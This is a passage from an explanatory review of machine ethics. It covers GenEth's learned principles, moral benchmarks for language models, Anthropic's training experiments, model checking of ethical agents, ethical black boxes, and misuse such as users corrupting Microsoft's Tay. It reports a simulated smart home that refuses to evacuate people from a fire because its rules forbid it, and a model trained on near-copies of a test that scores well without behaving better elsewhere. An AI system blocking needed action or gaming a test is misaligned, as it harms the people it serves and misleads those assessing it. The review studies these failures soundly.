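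The A-robot had a lot of outside help in the experiment: a laptop ran the simulations, a tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the researchers told it where the hole was. Winfield and colleagues call the robot "minimally ethical" and do not suggest that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield classes its ethics as consequentialist and finds it much harder to see how to build a robot that follows duties or virtues. Duties, at least, seem manageable, since Charisi and colleagues describe the unmanned aircraft's rules as a version of the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory, which is a theory of duties.

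### Learning a principle from cases

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, let a program find the principle. GenEth questions ethicists about particular cases, each with two possible actions. The ethicists name the features that matter, score both actions on them and decide which action is better. One set of cases concerns a car that can take control from its driver. In one of them, a person is standing in front of the car, and the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake:

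| Duty | Car takes control | Car leaves control to driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Keep within the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The ethicists judged that the car should take control. GenEth stores the differences between the two actions on each duty as an example of a correct preference, and the same numbers with their signs reversed as an example of a wrong one. It starts with a principle that makes every action preferable to every other. Then it raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle excludes all the wrong preferences. If this also excludes a correct one, GenEth adds an alternative clause to include it.

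Six driving cases produced a principle with five alternative clauses. Under the three simple clauses, one action is preferable to another if it does better at staying in lane, preventing a collision, or preventing imminent harm. The other two deal with speeding and the driver's autonomy, and allow for a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital.

GenEth avoids two of the drawbacks that the organisers associated with training. It learned from only six cases, and anyone can read the resulting principle and trace each clause to the cases behind it. But it is easy to find a case where the principle contradicts itself. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to miss a pedestrian, and the car could take over and hold its lane. Holding the lane is preferable under the first clause, while swerving is preferable under the clause on harm. The contradiction arises because none of the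 six cases set lane-keeping against someone's safety. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

Adding more cases does not help if nobody has thought to score a relevant feature. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicists have to add a feature or widen a scale. Charisi and colleagues make this point about learning systems in general. Designers still have to choose a moral theory when a machine learns its own ethical rules, because somebody has to configure it to attend to some features of the data and ignore others. If the data describe what an action led to but not why the agent did it, the machine cannot learn a theory on which motives matter, and the designers have chosen something close to consequentialism, perhaps without noticing.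 The argument is convincing for a system like GenEth, with five columns of scores. It is weaker for a system that learns from ordinary text, where people discuss motives, promises and consequences together, although somebody still selects the text and decides which answers to reward.

The boundary between the approaches is not firm either. The Dagstuhl organisers cite the Andersons' GenEth as an example of training, while Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, count the Andersons' work as hybrid because it combines duties with learning from experts' judgements. Charisi and colleagues, who reserve "hybrid" for systems that mix logical rules with statistical learning, knew of no one who had built one.

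None of these systems was close to a product. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, later described the ethical reasoners built so far as mostly "initial proofs of principle". Each system also had its own test cases, so nobody could say whether the aircraft's ranked list would have handled the Andersons' driving cases better than GenEth did.

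### A database of dilemmas

The database of moral dilemmas that Winfield and the other organisers proposed would have given every system the same test cases.

Large collections of moral test cases now exist, but they were written for language models, and most of the material does not come from philosophy. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. The examples are mainly clear-cut cases on which people largely agree. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 language models on 687 clear-cut and 680 ambiguous scenarios. In the clear-cut scenarios, most models chose the action that common sense favours. In the ambiguous ones, most showed no firm preference.

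A benchmark needs correct answers to score against, and a genuine dilemma has none. The ambiguous scenarios can therefore show what a model tends to choose, but not whether it chooses well. According to Dennis and Fisher (2024), polling the people affected does not supply the missing answers. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, they write that they do not believe eliciting stakeholders' values is enough to guarantee that a system is correct. The organisers' database would have been useful for comparing systems and for finding cases where they fail, as GenEth's principle does with the swerving driver, but it could not have ranked the systems by how moral they were.

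### Training language models

Training has since become the usual way to give a machine moral dispositions, and the machine is usually a language model. Developers train these models on written principles as well as examples. Anthropic trains its language model Claude on a "constitution" that describes how Claude should act and why. This training makes the behaviour described more likely but does not rule anything out, whereas the aircraft's agent compares every new plan with its ranked list before it acts.

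Whether such training carries over to new situations depends heavily on the training material. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic experimented on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not results in separate audits.

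The model trained on near-copies of the test learned to act well there but not elsewhere. This is a difficulty for the 2016 approach, in which designers collect moral problems with target judgements and train on those. It also bears on the group's open question of whether a moral machine needs the right reasons or only the right acts. The more successful training materials included explanations and advice, which fits the view that reasons help behaviour carry over to new situations. However, the stories also helped, and the experiments do not settle why.

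The problem remains unsolved. Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The organisers' criticism that training is error-prone has therefore held up well. Their worry about repeating it for each system now carries less weight, because thousands of products can be built on one general-purpose model, although developers still have to train each new model. Their concern about explanation is harder to assess. A language model will readily give reasons for a moral judgement, which few learning systems could do in 2016, but even a fluent reason may not be what produced the judgement.

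### Whether to build moral machines at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) dispute the assumption behind all this work that moral machines are worth building. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, they examine and reject the reasons machine ethicists usually give: that robots will inevitably take on larger roles in people's lives, that moral reasoning would prevent harm and immoral use, that the public needs to trust robots, that machines would reason better than people do, and that building them would teach us about human morality. They thought the question was urgent because funders were already putting large sums into the work.

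Their main alternative is to make machines safe. A lift door can injure someone, but the remedy is a sensor that stops it closing on people, and nobody proposes to give the lift moral judgement. They also object to the argument from inevitability. If every machine in a morally significant setting had to reason morally, a toaster would have to as well, since it can burn people.

Formosa and Ryan agree about the toaster but deny that safety is always enough. A robot that is merely safe will avoid pushing people into a river but will not rescue them from it. A robot nurse with too little medicine for all its patients has to weigh one person's safety against another's. Safety can also conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses a drug. Formosa and Ryan argue that some machines need moral reasoning in cases like these, at least where handing the decision to a human would be too slow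 or otherwise inappropriate. They see less need for it where a human can decide, as with Corti, an example they take from van Wynsberghe and Robbins. Corti listens to emergency calls and warns the operator of a possible heart attack, but leaves the decision to the operator.

Both sides could cite the experiment with the robots and the hole. Formosa and Ryan quote critics who say that a more capable robot would have saved everyone, but a more ethical one would not. That may be true of saving both, but it does not explain the 14 runs in which the robot saved neither, because the robot was fast enough to reach one and had no way to choose which.

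Formosa and Ryan do defeat the blanket objection, but their examples support a weaker conclusion than they suggest. A designer could program a medicine robot to accept a refusal, wait an hour and then call a nurse. This respects the patient's autonomy, and the designer does all the moral reasoning in advance. The method works as long as designers can foresee the situations a machine will meet. A toaster's maker can foresee nearly all of them. The aircraft's designers could not list every field and road it might face when short of fuel, so they gave it a way to compare them. The developers of a language model can foresee the least, because people may ask it anything, including whether to report a friend to the police.

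## Checking a machine's ethics and holding its makers to account

The organisers argued for explicit rules mainly because engineers can, in principle, prove that a machine follows them. A proof is attractive for a machine that will meet situations nobody foresaw, because its designers cannot test them all. The usual technique is model checking, a form of formal verification in which a program searches every possible run of a system.

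### How model checking works

The engineer gives the model checker a requirement and a model of the system. The model lists the states the system can be in and the possible steps between them. The requirement is a formula, usually in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The checker follows every branch from the initial state and tests the formula along the way. If the formula holds on every run, the engineer has a proof that the model meets the requirement. If it fails on one, the checker returns that run as a counterexample, and the engineer can look for the fault.

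A proof about a model is of little use if the model leaves out something the real system does. For some programs, engineers can avoid this problem by checking the code itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes how one tool, Agent Java PathFinder, searches every possible run of a robot's decision-making program before the robot goes into service. The requirement it checks can refer to the program's beliefs, for instance that the robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal.

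Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied this tool to the robot that keeps others out of a hole. They had to rewrite its consequence engine and replace the arena with a grid of 25 squares, because a robot in a real arena can be in infinitely many positions and the search might never end. The hole was in the middle square, and at each step, each of two simulated humans had an even chance of moving towards it.

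The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that no human ever fell in, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and the human. The researchers then tried a weaker requirement: if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in. This held for both humans, partly because of how the grid happened to be laid out. With both in danger at once, the robot might have had to abandon one it could reach, but the second human was then always on the far side of the hole. The second human fell in with a probability of about 72%.

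The researchers also checked the engine without a grid. They gave it four unnamed actions and let each have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 16 possible sets of outcomes for each action and 65,536 cases in all. The engine selected an action that put the human in the hole only when the other three actions would have done the same. This result is more useful than the one from the grid because it does not depend on anyone's position.

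### What the aircraft proof assumes

There is a similar proof for the unmanned aircraft, whose agent ranks plans by the principles they violate. Dennis and colleagues summarise it as showing that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical when it has an ethical one, and that it picks the least unethical plan when every plan violates some principle. Dennis and Fisher describe a check on the emergency landing, with an empty field as a fourth possible site. The checker went through every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field.

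The proof covers only what the agent "knows", because it takes the planner's labels as given (Dennis and Fisher, 2018, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*). If a camera misses the people in a field and the planner labels the field as empty, the agent may land on them without contradicting the theorem. The researchers also assumed that someone had separately tested or verified the agent's normal behaviour, which involves no ethical reasoning. They suggest verifying the ethical reasoning and checking the accuracy of the labels separately. Checking the labels is probably harder, since it depends on cameras, weather and people as well as logic.

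### The house that would not evacuate

A correct proof can still be about the wrong rules, so engineers distinguish verification from validation, which is checking that a system does what its users and society want. Dennis and Fisher learned this difference from a simulated smart home.

The programmers had given the home the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology for acts with both good and bad effects. Among other conditions, the good must outweigh the bad, and the bad effect must not be the means to the good one. A fire breaks out in the dark. The home can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation, but people can leave only if they can see. The programmers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity.

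The home refused to evacuate people because the doctrine forbade it. Having the lights on was a bad effect, though a tiny one, and it was also how people could see their way out. Checking that the home applied the doctrine correctly would have found no fault. Only checking it against a required outcome, such as always evacuating people in a fire, reveals the fault.

The developers could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of having the lights on, so that the cost becomes a side effect instead of a means. This works, but the home may then evacuate or not depending on whether a programmer attaches the cost to the light or to the electricity.

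They think many people would have approved the original values without noticing the problem. They therefore recommend checking both that the machine applies its moral theory correctly and that it does the right thing in specific scenarios. These scenarios can have clear answers, so engineers can use them without first solving the trolley problem.

### Testing learned systems

Formal verification of this kind is much harder for a machine that has learned its behaviour. Charisi and colleagues point out that engineers would first need a symbolic representation of what it has learned. They also think complex systems are too large to verify in full, whether or not they learn. Engineers can still prove properties of the core parts and tell regulators and buyers how much they have verified.

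Researchers have since begun formal work on learned systems. *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, cites recent work by Priya and Rao. They state ethical requirements in a logic of obligation and time, and have applied automated theorem proving to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, which American courts have used to predict reoffending. Such systems make one prediction about one person, so a requirement that covers all their outputs is fairly easy to state. Writing one for a language model is much harder because the model can give advice on any subject in any words.

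Most learned systems can therefore only be checked by testing. Charisi and colleagues recommend simulations that generate many varied situations, partly at random, and then adjust later tests to cover what earlier ones missed. Related methods can check a machine while it is running. Testing can cover more realistic situations than a proof, but it needs very many cases to rule out rare failures. After about three million independent decisions without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that a machine fails less than once in a million decisions, but this applies only to situations like those in the test. A test also loses value once developers train on something close to it, as Anthropic's experiments with Claude showed.

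In the ethical Turing test, proposed in 2000, a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. Anderson and Anderson gave this test to GenEth, their program that learns principles from ethicists' judgements. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions on reminding patients to take medicine, accepting a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of their 140 answers (88%), and on every question at least three of the five agreed with it.

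The score is less impressive than it looks. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions came from cases GenEth had learned from, so those questions mainly tested whether other ethicists agreed with the judgements in its training. None of the driving questions resembled the case of the driver who swerves to miss a pedestrian, where GenEth's principle contradicts itself.

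Charisi and colleagues object that critics could reuse all the old arguments against Alan Turing's original test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. A machine could also give matching answers without having the right reasons, which matter for questions the test doesn't cover.

Language models can do well even when people judge the models' reasons. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes a survey in which 286 American adults evaluated ten pairs of explanations of why an act was right or wrong. In each pair, a human had written one explanation and OpenAI's GPT-4 the other. The participants thought more highly of GPT-4's explanations. This is evidence that the model could justify moral judgments persuasively, but not that it would act well.

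### How safe is safe enough?

Somebody also has to decide how much evidence is enough. The implementation group at Dagstuhl compared such machines to aircraft autopilots. According to Fisher and colleagues, an autopilot counts as safe if it causes no accident in a "very high" number of cases. The group did not settle how high that number should be for a machine that makes moral decisions.

Charisi and colleagues asked whether the autopilot standard was too high for other machines, and whether they could meet it at all. An aircraft flies in a strictly defined corridor, while a car shares the road with whoever is there. But a malfunction in the air can kill hundreds of people, and a miscalculation on the road may kill nobody. They suggested considering how severe accidents are and how many people they involve, as well as how often they happen.

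Even a better accident measure would miss some moral failures. A care robot that tells its owner's secrets to relatives may never appear in accident statistics. A car could have few accidents and still protect its owner at the expense of pedestrians. Regulators would need separate requirements for such cases, and these were scarce in 2016. The British standard BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, listed issues for designers to consider but did not prescribe answers.

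### The ethical black box

Since no check rules out every failure, the group also considered what should happen after an accident. It agreed that some machines, such as driverless cars, need an ethical black box, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to log their internal decision process. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that this record would be critical to finding out why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible. They also thought the public was unlikely to trust robots without one.

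In *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021), Winfield described starting to program an ethical black box for robots. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then proposed a draft standard. The box stores time-stamped data on what the robot senses, what its motors do and what it decides, ideally with the reasons. Data can flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The box must also hold the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot.

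When its memory is full, the box overwrites the oldest records. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds may be enough to explain a collision, but not to explain how a care robot gradually discouraged someone from seeing a doctor. Longer recordings are more intrusive, since the box may store camera images and sound from inside a home.

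The draft's greatest weakness is that the field most important to machine ethics, the robot's decision and its reason, is optional. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a box that doesn't record why the robot acted. Even a full log might not help with a learned system, because its internal state may consist of millions of numbers that no investigator can interpret as a reason.

The draft was a request for comments and was not binding. The nearest adopted standard is IEEE 7001, from the engineering association IEEE, which covers the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (2021), by Winfield, Booth, Dennis and colleagues, presented it as a proposal, and IEEE has since ratified it. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the standard defines measurable levels of transparency for assessing an existing system or specifying what a new one must provide.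 Like other IEEE standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

European Union law requires new cars to carry event data recorders, which store data such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. The EU's AI Act also includes automatic logging of events in its rules for high-risk systems. Neither specifically requires a record of moral reasoning.

### Who needs to understand the machine

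IEEE 7001 sets separate levels of transparency for different audiences. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* lists these audiences as users, certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers and the general public. Charisi and colleagues had already considered what most of these groups need.

Users need to know how a machine will behave before they rely on it. The owner of a care robot might choose between privacy settings, though many people will keep the default. A button marked "Why did you do that?" could prompt the robot to explain its last action, and a robot that simulates consequences could also show what it would do in an imagined situation. Winfield and colleagues' black box could supply the data for such explanations, but they admit that letting a robot consult its own box breaks the rule that data flow only one way.

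Regulators need the machine's ethical rules in a form they can read and compare with a standard. Charisi and colleagues imagine a common "Ethics Markup Language" for this. Lawyers and expert witnesses also need to understand how the machine applied its rules in a particular case, but manufacturers may treat that information as a trade secret.

The public needs enough information to decide which machines it wants and to lobby its representatives. Charisi and colleagues add that if society is to have confidence in the ethics of driverless cars, it should accept some collective responsibility for them. The case for sharing responsibility is stronger if the public had a real say in choosing the cars' rules. Publishing the rules is not enough to justify it, because a pedestrian can know them without having agreed to them.

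An explanation of a learned system that everyone can follow may not be accurate. Charisi and colleagues describe systems that weigh a million features, of which an explanation can mention only the most important few. They compare such explanations to telling children that babies come from a shop.

### Misuse, culture and democratic control

A proof about a program applies only while the machine runs that program. If someone tampered with the aircraft's ranking of principles, the agent would follow the new ranking just as reliably. Fisher and colleagues called such malicious or mischievous interference "the dark side" of moral machines. They thought rules and training had different weaknesses.

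If a machine learns from its users, they can corrupt it without touching its code. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016, two months before the seminar, and withdrew it 16 hours later because users had taught it to make offensive statements. People can also manipulate a machine without malice. Charisi and colleagues imagine children who discover that driverless cars slow down for them and make a game of it, until annoyed passengers get the safeguard disabled. They also warn that governments, companies and criminals may build harmful systems on purpose. Verification offers little protection against these builders, who have no reason to submit their machines for checking.

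A well-meaning manufacturer can also do harm by building its own society's moral code into a machine and selling that machine in another society. Charisi and colleagues call this "cultural imperialism" and expect the machine's conduct to gradually change the morals of the people who live with it. In the aircraft's design, the manufacturer's values would enter through the order of the principles, which anyone can read and a local regulator could change. They are harder to find in a trained system, where they are spread through the examples and the choice of target judgements. A government could also use local control to impose rules that many of its citizens reject.

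Matthias's talk addressed the political side of this problem. The abstract at Lingnan University lists human dignity and autonomy, people's authority over the machine, and democratic control of autonomous agents and the ethics built into them. Matthias thought discussions of artificial morality commonly overlooked these issues. None of the technical checks would settle them. A care robot could follow verified rules, record every decision and explain itself clearly, and still overrule an old person even though neither that person nor any elected body had chosen those rules.
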